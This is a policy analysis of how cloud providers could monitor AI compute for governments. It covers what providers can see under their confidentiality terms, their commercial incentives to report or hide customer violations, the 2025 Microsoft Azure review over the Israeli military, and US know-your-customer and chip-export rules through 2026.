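# Cloud Providers, Customer Confidentiality and Dishonesty in the Monitoring of AI Compute

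## What a cloud provider can see, and what it has promised not to look at

Companies that train or run large AI models often rent the hardware from cloud providers, mostly in the form of large clusters of specialised chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market. Because so much AI work runs on the machines of so few companies, governments have tried to get providers to identify their customers, measure what those customers use and report whatever breaks the rules. But providers have promised the same customers confidentiality, and may have their own reasons to keep quiet or lie. This kind of oversight therefore depends on what a provider can know and whether it reports it truthfully.

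### Renting chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. A large model needs thousands of these chips in one place, plus land, power, cooling and fast network links. Few AI companies want to pay for all that up front, so most rent. The customer picks a type and number of chips, gets remote access to the machines, loads its own software and data, and pays for the hours it uses. The provider keeps the building and the hardware running, which it can do without knowing what the software is for.

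Most of the rented computing time that interests governments is spent on training or inference. In training, a model learns from a large dataset. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. They look different to the provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expected a frontier training run that year to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with the machines exchanging data with each other in regular patterns and very little data with the internet. Inference serves outside users, so traffic has to flow in and out.

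Training computation matters to a regulator because new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, tend to appear first in models that took a lot of computation to train. The amount spent on inference is also useful to know, since it indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast.

### Why the provider, and in what role

AI companies could report on themselves, and under many rules they do. Heim and colleagues doubt that self-reporting will stay reliable as the incentives to obscure results grow. Chips are harder to obscure because an inspector can find and count them. Their owner can also withhold them. One provider serves several AI companies, and it can ignore nearly all its customers because only a handful rent enough hardware to train a frontier model. Providers can be compared to banks, which must identify their clients and keep records for the authorities, though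 there are far fewer providers than banks. A rental can also end on any day, whereas a government can't easily recall a chip after allowing its export.

The paper proposes four roles for providers:

- A securer protects the customer's work, for example by keeping thieves away from a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).
- A record keeper stores information about who used what, so that investigators can trace a harmful system back to its developer.
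- A verifier checks what customers claim. If a customer says it is training several small models, the provider can compare that statement with the pattern of use.
- An enforcer withholds machines, for instance until a developer shows that it has notified the government of a very large training run.

Providers already do much of the first two for business reasons, because customers want security and they need records for billing. Heim and colleagues think current security would stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed ones. The other two roles are more awkward, since they can set a provider against a paying customer. Reporting to a government is a further step, since a provider might keep records for years and hand them over only when it receives a legal demand.

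### Four layers of information

The information a cloud provider could record or verify falls into four layers, from least to most sensitive. The first three are usage metadata, which the provider learns without inspecting customer content. The fourth is the content itself, meaning the code, training data, model weights, prompts and outputs that a customer stores or processes on the rented machines.

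Cloud providers normally hold customers' names, billing addresses, card and bank details, tax numbers and the internet addresses from which people log in. From these records, providers can see who pays for an account, but that may not be who benefits from it, and a determined customer can fake much of the information. Know-your-customer checks therefore try to establish who is really behind an account. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already share some customer records with other companies to prevent fraud and market services.

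Every provider also knows which chips a customer used, how many, and for how long, because it bills for them. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours used gives an upper limit on the computation in any single training run the customer could have carried out there. The same figures would be useful to a competitor, since they show roughly how much the customer is spending and when a big project began. Heim and colleagues consider this information very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. The provider could falsify it easily, because it keeps the records.

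The third layer is hardware and network signals, such as power draw, traffic between machines, and how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers collect the coarser signals to keep their equipment healthy, and some also collect the finer ones. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often use such data to understand workloads and tune their services. These signals can help distinguish training from inference. A customer can disguise them, but doing so would probably slow the work. Heim and colleagues concede that some of the signals might expose details of the customer's data, which makes the line between metadata and content less clear.

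The last layer is content, which sits on the provider's hardware, though providers typically design their systems so that they cannot inspect it. Content would reveal nearly everything about a customer's business. It is also the only place to find several of the things a safety regulator would most like to know, including what kind of data went into a model, whether the developer ran a particular safety test, and which model is now serving the public. In *Compute Monitoring*, a legal analysis of such schemes, Lu (2025) expects the conflict to arise here. A government that wants to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one of similar size may ask the provider to open the content.

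A provider can still investigate a customer to some extent using only the outer layers. In 2025, after reporting by The Guardian, Microsoft reviewed how Israel's Ministry of Defense was using its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft (2025) said that it never opened the ministry's content and instead reviewed its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. It found evidence for parts of the newspaper's account, including figures on the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Based on these business records alone, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's services. But journalists had already told Microsoft what to look for, and it seems doubtful that it would have noticed a problem from the same records without them.

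### What the three largest providers promise

In its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It will disclose content to a government only when the law or such an order requires it, and will tell the customer about the order unless the law forbids it. A separate privacy notice covers account information. AWS needs much less justification to cut off a customer than to access its content. It may terminate an account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", and may suspend one if it reasonably judges that the customer's use could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability.

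The "maintain or provide" exception is broad on paper, but AWS narrows it through technical design. Its current rented machines run on a platform called Nitro, which AWS says gives no one, whatever their rank, a way to log in to the host computers or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff use a limited set of logged commands. AWS has also written this into its service terms, citing a review of Nitro by the security firm NCC Group. Outsiders can examine a claim about how a machine works more easily than a promise of good conduct.

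Microsoft (2025) gave more detail in the April 2025 edition of its data protection addendum, which it has since reissued, most recently in November 2026. The April 2025 terms let Microsoft compile statistics from usage logs, without analysing content, for purposes such as billing, sales commissions, capacity planning and financial reporting. The listed purposes do not include finding out what a customer's computation is for. The promise of non-disclosure covers personal data and any other confidential customer information as well as content, so it may well protect chip-hours too. If police ask for data, Microsoft tries to redirect the request to the customer. If the law compels Microsoft to answer, it notifies the customer unless the law prohibits that. It gives no third party the encryption keys to its platform.

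Microsoft gives its engineers no standing access to customer content; they must request temporary access, and the system logs each request. Microsoft says customers who switch on Customer Lockbox can approve or reject an engineer's request themselves. It also states in its Azure documentation that it "doesn't inspect, approve, or monitor applications that customers deploy".

Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* gives some evidence of how well these promises hold when governments demand data. It lists 190 law-enforcement requests about enterprise customers in the second half of 2025. Microsoft had to hand over content in 45 cases and only non-content data, such as subscriber details, in 49. None of the disclosures included Azure content belonging to a commercial, public-sector or educational customer. These are Microsoft's own figures, though, and they exclude national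 security orders, which the company is allowed to publish only in broad ranges and does not break down by customer type.

Lu finds Google's terms less explicit than those of the other two providers. Under the *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, the customer instructs Google to process its data to "provide, secure, and monitor" the services, and Google authorises staff to access that data only as strictly necessary to follow the customer's instructions. The word "monitor" leaves some room for interpretation, but it refers to monitoring the services, and it would be a stretch to read it as permission to inspect training runs for a regulator.

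All three companies promise not to look at customer data and also disclaim responsibility for knowing what it contains. Google accepts no obligation to assess customer data for information subject to specific legal requirements. Microsoft does not determine whether a customer's data is subject to any particular law, and AWS makes customers responsible for their own content. Lu found no public indication that the leading providers examine the details of the models their customers train. This is good for privacy, but it also suits providers that would prefer not to know what their customers are doing.

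Providers encrypt stored data, but whoever controls the key can decrypt it, and by default that is often the provider. Lu notes that AWS and Azure customers who don't want to rely on promises can control their own keys. Google lists encryption among the controls that customers may set for themselves. If the customer controls the key, an order served on the provider might yield only encrypted data. The degree of control varies. In the standard Azure version, the customer's key is still stored in a Microsoft vault, although Microsoft says its employees can't directly access it.

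Encryption keys protect stored data, but a chip must normally decrypt data to compute on it, and whoever runs the machine could in principle read it then. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing, so that the provider's staff and software cannot reach it. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software it is running, which is called attestation. All three providers offer some form of confidential computing, and AWS presents Nitro itself as protection for code and data in use. Confidential computing moves providers from promising not to read customers' content towards being unable to read it. Lu argues that providers might then be unable to obey a rule requiring detailed reports on training data unless they first built a way around their own protections. They would still know who rented the machines, how many, and for how long.

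### Honest, reluctant and dishonest providers

Suppose a customer declares a batch of small experiments, but the traffic between its machines looks like one enormous training run. An honest provider asks the customer about the discrepancy and reports it where the rules require a report. A reluctant provider does only what the rules require, so it files the customer's declaration on time but never compares it with the traffic logs. A dishonest provider sees the mismatch and reports small experiments anyway, or expects to be asked and turns off the logging so that it will have nothing to report.

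From outside, that last manoeuvre can look just like reluctance, because both leave a regulator with no information. They differ in what the provider was trying to avoid. The privacy terms don't help to tell them apart, since a provider that says it doesn't monitor its customers' applications may be keeping its word or using that promise as an excuse.

Many providers are also in the AI business. Google and Amazon develop their own models, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 the close ties between OpenAI and Microsoft, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. Such a provider can see how much computation its rivals buy from it. The AWS customer agreement expressly reserves each side's right to build products that compete with the other's. Sinnet, the company that operates AWS's Beijing region, promises in its service terms not to compete with a customer by using usage data tied to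 that customer's account, which suggests that customers have considered this risk.

When a developer trains on its own machines, the confidentiality problem largely disappears, because no customer contract stops a company from looking at its own work. But no independent party sees that work either. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover internal use, so that a technology company can't avoid them by saying it isn't a customer. The company would then have to report, but it would still be reporting on itself.

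## Why providers hesitate: revenue, reputation and the fear of being seen as spies

Suppose a cloud provider notices that one of its customers may be breaking the rules. It can report the customer and probably lose its business, or keep quiet and go on collecting the rent. A provider that cares only about money will cooperate when

*qF* > *m* + *L*

where *m* is the margin it earns from the suspect customer, *L* is the margin it would lose from other customers who feel watched, *F* is the penalty for not cooperating, and *q* is the chance that someone finds out.

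Suppose the suspect customer brings in $40 million a year, the provider expects to lose another $20 million from nervous customers, and the penalty is $300 million. Cooperation then costs $60 million and silence costs $300 million times *q*, which are equal when *q* is 20%. If the provider thinks regulators catch fewer than one in five such cases, silence is cheaper. If the penalty were only $50 million, silence would be cheaper even if the provider were certain to be caught.

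The formula leaves out conscience, the cost of running a compliance department, and the chance that the suspicion is wrong. Providers care a good deal about that last risk. A working draft of *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the US president, discusses the problem. Providers usually have to guess from incomplete signs whether a customer is abusing their services, and one that wrongly cuts off an innocent customer may lose business or have to pay damages, with little legal protection.

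The formula also holds only if silence saves *L*, which it does not always do. Once a law makes every provider report, a wary foreign customer may leave whether or not its own provider obeys, because it can't tell which providers do. A provider that quietly disobeys then keeps *m* but saves little of *L*. Fear of losing trust would therefore probably lead mainly to lobbying before a rule passes, while the wish to keep a particular customer would lead mainly to evasion afterwards.

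### What a suspect customer is worth

The best recent evidence on *m* comes from companies that rent chips to Chinese customers. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Until then, those companies could rent advanced Nvidia chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The rule made a whole class of the data centres' good customers suspect within a week.

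*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the early effects. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers in the region that they couldn't ship servers already on order. The report puts the amount involved at about $11 billion or more in 2026, but this figure comes from trade statistics and covers hardware, not rent. For rentals, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that had fallen through or been delayed since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI (2026), a news site that summarises other outlets.

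This large sum isn't *m*, because it is a total for many companies, includes both delayed and cancelled deals, and counts business rather than margin. It also measures the effect of a legal restriction, which affected providers whether or not they would have cooperated with anyone. But it does show that the customers regulators worry about most can be very large.

How much a provider loses when such a customer leaves depends on how soon someone else rents the machines, and at what price. The $40 million customer, for example, might pay $100 million a year in rent against $60 million in costs. If it leaves and the machines stand empty for a year, the provider loses nearly the whole $100 million, because it still has to pay for the chips and the building and saves only on electricity. Adding the $20 million for *L* raises the break-even *q* to almost 40%. But if another customer takes the machines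 at once for 7% less rent, the loss is only $7 million and the break-even *q* falls to 9%.

The 7% comes from Stan (2026), who reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen by about that much in a month, while Asian data centres courted American customers and thousands of B300s went up for sale. Providers could bear a fall of that size, but prices could fall further. In late November Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer, described Anthropic handing back rented chips and SpaceX cutting its rents, and took this as an early sign of a glut. Providers can more easily turn customers away on principle when chips are scarce than in a glut, when they need every tenant, so the same penalty and the same inspections could work well one year and badly the next.

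*F* doesn't have to come from a government either. Stan, citing CNBC, wrote that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds, the smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI computing, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit had been half the capacity. A neocloud that can't get chips has no business, so this threat may weigh more than any fine. The sellers would still have to find out who the tenants are. China, meanwhile, has threatened countermeasures over the rule, and a provider with other business there might have to add those to its cost of cooperating.

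### What it costs to look like an informant

*L* is harder to measure, because customers who leave rarely explain why. The industry's best-known precedent is from the summer of 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from American internet companies. That August, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated that US cloud firms would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the damage might reach $180 billion.

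Castro got his range by assuming that US firms would lose 10% of the foreign market in the low case and 20% in the high case. He relied partly on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Of the respondents outside the United States, 10% said they had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56% said they were less likely to use one.

Some customers did leave. The German government, for example, announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon. In 2015 ITIF wrote that the damage to the whole US technology industry would probably far exceed $35 billion. But the cloud business itself kept growing very fast. Annual sales at Amazon Web Services rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that by 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google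 held about two-thirds of a world market worth roughly $180 billion.

This doesn't prove that *L* was zero, because the companies might have grown even faster without Snowden's disclosures, and nobody can observe whether they would have. But it does suggest that customers' angry survey answers are a poor guide to what they will do when moving is expensive and the alternatives are worse.

The resentment has outlasted the forecasts, and governments have turned some of it into rules. ITIF says that France's security label for cloud services, SecNumCloud, effectively prevents American providers from counting as "trusted". NSTAC described proposed European requirements that would limit the highest security rating to companies beyond the reach of foreign law. Some large US providers had already formed partnerships with non-US firms to satisfy such demands, and these partnerships restrict the American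 company's own access to the data. Distrust thus leads providers to accept a real loss of access in advance, which also leaves less for a US regulator to ask them for.

AI reporting would touch an issue that is already sensitive. In 2024 a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that American plans to have cloud providers report on foreign AI training raised privacy and trade-secret concerns, and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo, who report this, add that the objection may partly reflect the influence of Mistral, a French AI company with good access to Macron. Concern about sovereignty can be sincere and also help a domestic competitor, so it's hard to know how much of the objection reflects lost trust.

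Other customers worry less about the US government than about the provider itself, because they rent from a company that builds rival models. Reporting rules could give that company more of their secrets. Under the 2024 US proposal, as Allison and Triolo describe it, a provider would have had to report the expected size of a foreign customer's training run, its start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. Providers don't need most of this information for billing, but it would greatly interest their own AI teams.

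So far, though, this worry hasn't stopped AI companies from renting from one another. SpaceX, Anthropic's provider in Parekh's account, owns the rival developer xAI. Parekh treats the returned chips as a matter of supply, and nothing in his account suggests that Anthropic feared for its secrets. Developers seem to accept the risk when they need the chips badly enough. Strictly separating the staff who file reports from the staff who build models would probably address much of the remaining worry.

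### What the industry says against identity checks

Providers have voiced most of their objections in a dispute over know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which began before anyone proposed applying the checks to AI. An executive order of January 2021 told the US Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers, as a measure against hackers. The NSTAC report criticized the idea in 2023. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule anyway in January 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would also have made providers report foreigners who train large AI models.

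Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, and Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, led the work on the NSTAC report. Amazon later said that Schmidt had acted as a member of the committee, whose members approved the recommendations unanimously. The White House had asked for ideas that kept a "voluntary, private sector-driven" system, so the committee started from terms that favoured voluntary measures, and Amazon's influence alone does not explain the result.

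Critics argue that identity rules would miss the people they are meant to catch. Several experts told the committee that the rules would do "more harm than good", because skilled state-backed hackers would pass as Americans or break into somebody else's account, and demand for convincing false identities would enlarge the market in stolen ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include major cloud providers, repeated the argument to the Commerce Department in its 2024 *Comments*. ITIF added that a customer could stay just below any reporting threshold.

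Bryson Bort, the founder of a security company, told The Record in *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* that KYC adds a step for the attacker but doesn't solve the problem alone. The case for KYC is stronger for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, describes hackers who rent virtual servers, use them quickly and abandon them before anyone can investigate. Nobody can train a frontier model that way, or with a stolen credit card, because training takes thousands of chips for weeks and the provider will want to know who is paying. Shell companies and resellers remain a serious problem.

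Neither side had much data. According to the NSTAC draft, the committee saw no rigorous studies of the trade-offs, and one government official told it that there were no figures on whether identity checks would help. The committee still concluded that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse, although its evidence showed little more than that their benefit was unproven.

**The checks would cost too much.** CCIA warned that providers would have to drop free security services that small businesses and charities rely on. The burden would also be heavier for companies much smaller than Amazon. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition are small or medium-sized, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity official in the Obama administration, agreed that the checks would be expensive. Banks spent billions on theirs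 after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But Daniel told The Record that the national security concerns were clear and might justify the investment, and he asked whether a cheaper method could find the same bad accounts.

For AI there probably is one, because the 2024 proposal joined two very different duties. The first, checking the identity of every foreign customer, involves enormous numbers of people, including domestic customers, since a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. Most of the cost complaints concern this duty. The second, reporting on AI, would at first have covered only the handful of foreign companies with enough money and skill to train the most advanced models, as Allison and Triolo point out. Objections to the identity checks are therefore little reason to oppose the AI reports.

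Collecting customers' identity records endangers privacy, since copies of passports and company records would attract thieves. CCIA listed possible conflicts with European data protection law and the privacy laws of sixteen US states, and feared that other governments would copy the rule to go after dissidents and journalists. NSTAC heard that people living under authoritarian governments might stop using American services. These are good objections to a scheme that covers everyone, but they are much weaker when the customer is a company renting ten thousand chips. Providers also already share some customer records with other companies, so it's hard to argue that any sharing would be a betrayal.

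**It turns providers into spies.** This is *L* stated as an objection. NSTAC reported a fear that Europeans would see the checks as "a new U.S. surveillance initiative". CCIA wrote that the AI reports "will compromise the public's trust in U.S. IaaS providers". IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the industry's term for rented computing. The think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that even the appearance of government interference might lead law-abiding foreigners to choose a provider from another country.

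ITIF went further and said that providers don't collect specific information about what customers use their services for, partly because it is "none of their business". That is fair for customer content but less convincing for usage metadata, which providers already study for their own purposes. ITIF made a better argument against the comparison with banks, which is that a bank sees the substance of a transaction while a cloud provider generally can't see what its customers are doing. A provider's report would therefore often contain little more than a name and a quantity of computing, and a government would have to decide whether that is worth having.

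A senior Biden administration official responded to the NSTAC report by telling The Record that in most industries "responsible companies understand who their customers are", especially when those customers could misuse the product. Mark Montgomery, who had run a US commission on cybersecurity strategy, said the report made him wonder whether anyone in the industry believed cloud computing needed higher standards.

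Allison and Triolo took the foreign customers' worry more seriously and proposed a way to address it. AI developers would report to their own national governments, which would exchange selected information on agreed terms. A US provider would only confirm that its customer had notified the right authority, and wouldn't routinely send details of foreign training runs to Washington. A French company would then have much less reason to see its American provider as an informant. The arrangement would depend on every government involved being competent and honest, and Allison and Triolo admit that bringing in China would be a major challenge.

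The November 2026 rule has given some customers less reason to move to foreign providers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule controls the use of the chips themselves in data centres that serve companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. These companies gain little by leaving an American provider for a Malaysian one with the same Nvidia hardware. A German company that dislikes American oversight can still move to a European provider, so the industry's warning holds for customers like that.

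### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft had to make this choice in public, under pressure from journalists and its own staff rather than a regulator. On August 6 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

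In May of that year, Microsoft had said that a review of its work for the Israeli military found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it conceded that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. Nine days after the August article, it announced a second review, with help from the law firm Covington & Burling.

Microsoft's review relied on the company's own business records and never opened the Israeli defence ministry's content. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that, as a result of the review, the company had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit within the ministry. He cited two principles, that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that it respects its customers' privacy. He also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information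 that Microsoft couldn't get itself because of its privacy commitments.

The provider was admitting that its confidentiality promises had kept it from learning about a use that its own terms prohibited. It acted only after other people had broken the customer's confidence. In the formula, *q* was low until someone leaked, then jumped to nearly 100%.

No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft workers, called the decision an unprecedented win but complained that the company had cut off only a small part of its business with the Israeli military. An Israeli official said it would not harm the army's operations. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, well before Microsoft switched anything off. If so, the main effect on the unit was the inconvenience of moving its data.

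The case also complicates *L*. Much of the pressure on Microsoft came from people who thought it hadn't looked closely enough, including employees who had protested for months and some it had fired, whereas the formula assumes that customers punish a provider for looking too closely. Refusing to investigate can therefore damage a provider's reputation too, and that damage belongs on the other side of the inequality along with *F*. Still, Microsoft withdrew services from a government customer without a court order, relying on press reports and its own business records. Defence ministries in other countries that already worry about depending on American technology may care more about that than about whether anyone read their files.

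### Telling lost trust from a convenient argument

Most of the evidence for a large *L* consists of predictions, made mostly by people who work for providers or their trade groups. They may be right, since providers talk to their customers every day. But a company that wanted to avoid regulation for ordinary commercial reasons would make the same predictions, so it helps to ask what evidence would be different if the predictions were true.

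If US reporting rules made foreign customers distrust American providers, one sign would be customers moving to providers outside the US. A foreign company that pays more for a slower European service and gives the reporting rules as its reason has probably lost trust, while one that leaves Amazon for Google to get a lower price has not. Providers know which bids they lost and often why. They could show regulators these records in confidence, which would be much more persuasive than another survey of customers' intentions.

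A rule that covers only some customers would allow a proper comparison. If the AI reporting duty in the 2024 proposal took effect, it would apply to foreign developers but not American ones. Any later drop in foreign developers' spending with US providers, relative to that of similar American developers, would be a rough estimate of *L*. It would only be rough because trade disputes and exchange rates also affect foreign customers more than domestic ones.

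A provider that is worried about trust should prefer reports on a few very large customers to reports on everyone, and totals of chip-hours to details of models. It should also welcome a scheme in which customers report to their own governments. If it opposes every version of a reporting rule equally strongly, trust is probably not its main concern. The record is mixed by this test. CCIA and ITIF both offered alternatives, but these were programmes against hacking and abuse in general, and would have given a government little information about who was training large models.

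Another useful comparison is between what companies tell regulators and what they tell investors. A listed company that expects a rule to drive away much of its foreign business ought to warn its shareholders. They can sue if it misleads them, whereas companies don't get sued for making pessimistic comments on a proposed regulation.

The November 2026 rule may soon provide a better test than any of these. If customers whom the rule doesn't affect start to leave, such as a Japanese carmaker or a German university that could keep renting from an American provider as before, the industry's warnings about trust will look much stronger than they did after 2013. The $12.58 billion that SemiAnalysis counted doesn't show whether customers have lost trust, because it reflects business that the rule obstructed directly.

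## Identifying customers and reporting them under US rules

A cloud provider has to identify a customer before it can report them. Since 2023, US officials have proposed or adopted several rules that rely on providers to do this through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A 2024 proposal would have required providers to report what AI models their foreign customers train. The rule now in force requires a licence before a data centre serves certain customers, depending on where their parent company is headquartered.

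### How a check works, and how it fails

Suppose a Singapore company founded eight months ago wants to rent 900 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre for a year.

The provider starts by collecting the company's legal name and address, the name of the person who signs for it, and its means of payment. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal also listed email addresses, telephone numbers, the IP addresses the customer logs in from, and the date and time of each login. If the company is honest, its bank already has most of this information, but a year of login records would also show where its engineers are and roughly when they work.

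If the Singapore company is a reseller, it will rent the chips out again, so the provider's records about it can be accurate and still not identify who is using the chips. The 2024 proposal would have made US providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. The i2Coalition, the trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of a provider "ignores market realities" about who has access to customer information.

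Next the provider traces ownership, because US controls on advanced chips apply to a company with a Chinese parent wherever it operates. Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, advises exporters to follow the chain of ownership to the ultimate beneficial owner, meaning whoever owns or controls the company in the end. The Singapore company might belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a fund in the Cayman Islands. This step requires the customer to reveal its investors, whose identities a young company may guard more closely than its code, especially if the provider also builds AI models.

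Shell companies defeat many ownership checks. The 2024 proposal would have counted anyone with at least 25% of a company, or with substantial control over it, as a beneficial owner. Five investors with 20% each could own a whole company without any of them reaching 25%, and the provider would have to work out who controlled it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, partly addressed this problem in guidance of May 2025. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, the guidance tells companies to check a customer's date of incorporation and ownership structure. If they cannot determine where the customer or its parent is headquartered, that is a red flag, so an opaque structure should count against the customer. Crowell, another law firm, notes that the bureau expects these steps for every new customer, even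 if nothing looks suspicious.

The provider then compares the names it has found with government lists of restricted companies and people. Software does this in seconds, and the customer has to disclose almost nothing more unless it shares a name with someone on a list and must prove it is a different person or company. But a company founded eight months ago is unlikely to be on any list.

Subsidiaries of listed companies are a harder case. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on listed companies to foreign companies in which they own at least 50%. After trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year from November 10, 2025, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. PolicyRisk's digest of federal notices, *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, lists a further notice that extends the suspension. While the suspension lasts, a listed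 company's ownership of a customer doesn't by itself forbid a provider from dealing with that customer.

Once the customer is using the machines, the provider has to check whether the customer has crossed any threshold that triggers a further duty. The provider already knows how many chips it has rented out, so the customer loses no extra privacy until someone reports the number. But each provider sees only its own machines. If the Singapore company rents 450 chips from each of two providers, both see a customer of moderate size. Only a government or a shared register could receive both figures and add them up.

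The 2024 proposal would also require the provider to keep records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and US export rules generally require five. The provider may therefore hold a list of the customer's owners and logins for years after the rental ends, and it could suffer a break-in or receive a court order in that time. How useful the records are to an investigator depends on what the provider asked at the start, and a reluctant provider can fill in every required field and learn very little.

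After these checks, the provider serves the customer, refuses it, or reports it. If the Malaysian provider can't establish who is behind the Singapore company, it should refuse, but the company can then try another data centre, which will have to begin its own checks without any of the first provider's information. Reporting would prevent that, but it also reduces the customer's confidentiality the most, since the provider can't take the information back and the customer may never learn that it was shared.

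### From a 2023 proposal to a draft rule

In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set out how such checks could work for AI, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to agree on a threshold of computing power with the industry and keep adjusting it. The threshold would be high enough to exclude customers who weren't developing frontier models. Providers would keep records on the customers above it and report high-risk ones. The government would need a competent office to run the scheme and would have to persuade other countries to adopt something similar, since customers could otherwise move to providers abroad.

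They saw this as more precise than controlling chip sales. An export ban applies equally to every buyer in a country, whereas a provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and cut the customer off if something looks wrong.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued later the same month, required the Commerce Department to make providers report foreign customers who train large models. The department's proposal of January 2024 combined this requirement with the 2021 order on identity checks. The proposal reversed the sequence in Egan and Heim's scheme, which would have applied a threshold first and examined only the customers above it. Providers would instead have identified every foreign customer and then reported the very few who trained large models.

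A provider would have had to file a report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The first part would have identified the customer with the same details as the identity check, including payment details and login addresses. The second would have described the training run, including its size, dates and main type of chip, and the customer's cybersecurity, including how the model weights were protected.

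A provider's billing records would have shown the type of chip and an upper limit on the operations. The provider would have had no similar record of the planned end date or the customer's internal security policies, so it would have had to ask the customer and pass on the answers. If the customer had lied, the provider would have filed a false report in good faith, and the government would have had trouble distinguishing it from one the provider had falsified.

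The proposal defined cloud infrastructure partly by whether a customer can run software "that is not predefined". In its comments, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2024) warned that this definition could cover blockchain networks, which have no central operator to check anybody's identity.

The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require reports on training runs but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place. Later rules have dealt with cloud customers through controls on chip exports, where the bureau's powers are older and better established.

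### The January 2026 licence condition

On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on licensing chip sales to China. It had presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now decides case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions, two of which concern people who will use the chips remotely.

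The exporter must certify that the recipient of the chips will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The application must describe those procedures and state that the facility will manage and limit what it rents out, including for AI training and inference. The exporter must also name every remote user that is based, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The law firm Pillsbury reads this as a duty to identify the cloud customers and verify the safeguards of any recipient that rents out chips.

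Nearly all of a Chinese cloud company's customers are in China. Taken literally, the condition could therefore require an American chip seller to send the US government a list of everyone who will use the new chips. Few customers would expect that when they open an account. The list also can't include customers who sign up after the application is filed, so it becomes less useful from the day the chips arrive.

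The rule is much stricter about the chips than about the customers. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in the deal, must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The recipient runs the customer checks, and the exporter, which has an interest in making the sale, certifies the procedures. The bureau says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but confirming who logs in to a data centre in China is much harder than measuring a chip. The bureau estimates that the application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, which can't include much time for tracing owners.

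The January rule kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies outside China. A Chinese company in Malaysia was therefore unlikely to be able to buy an H200 there, but it could rent one.

### The rule of November 2026

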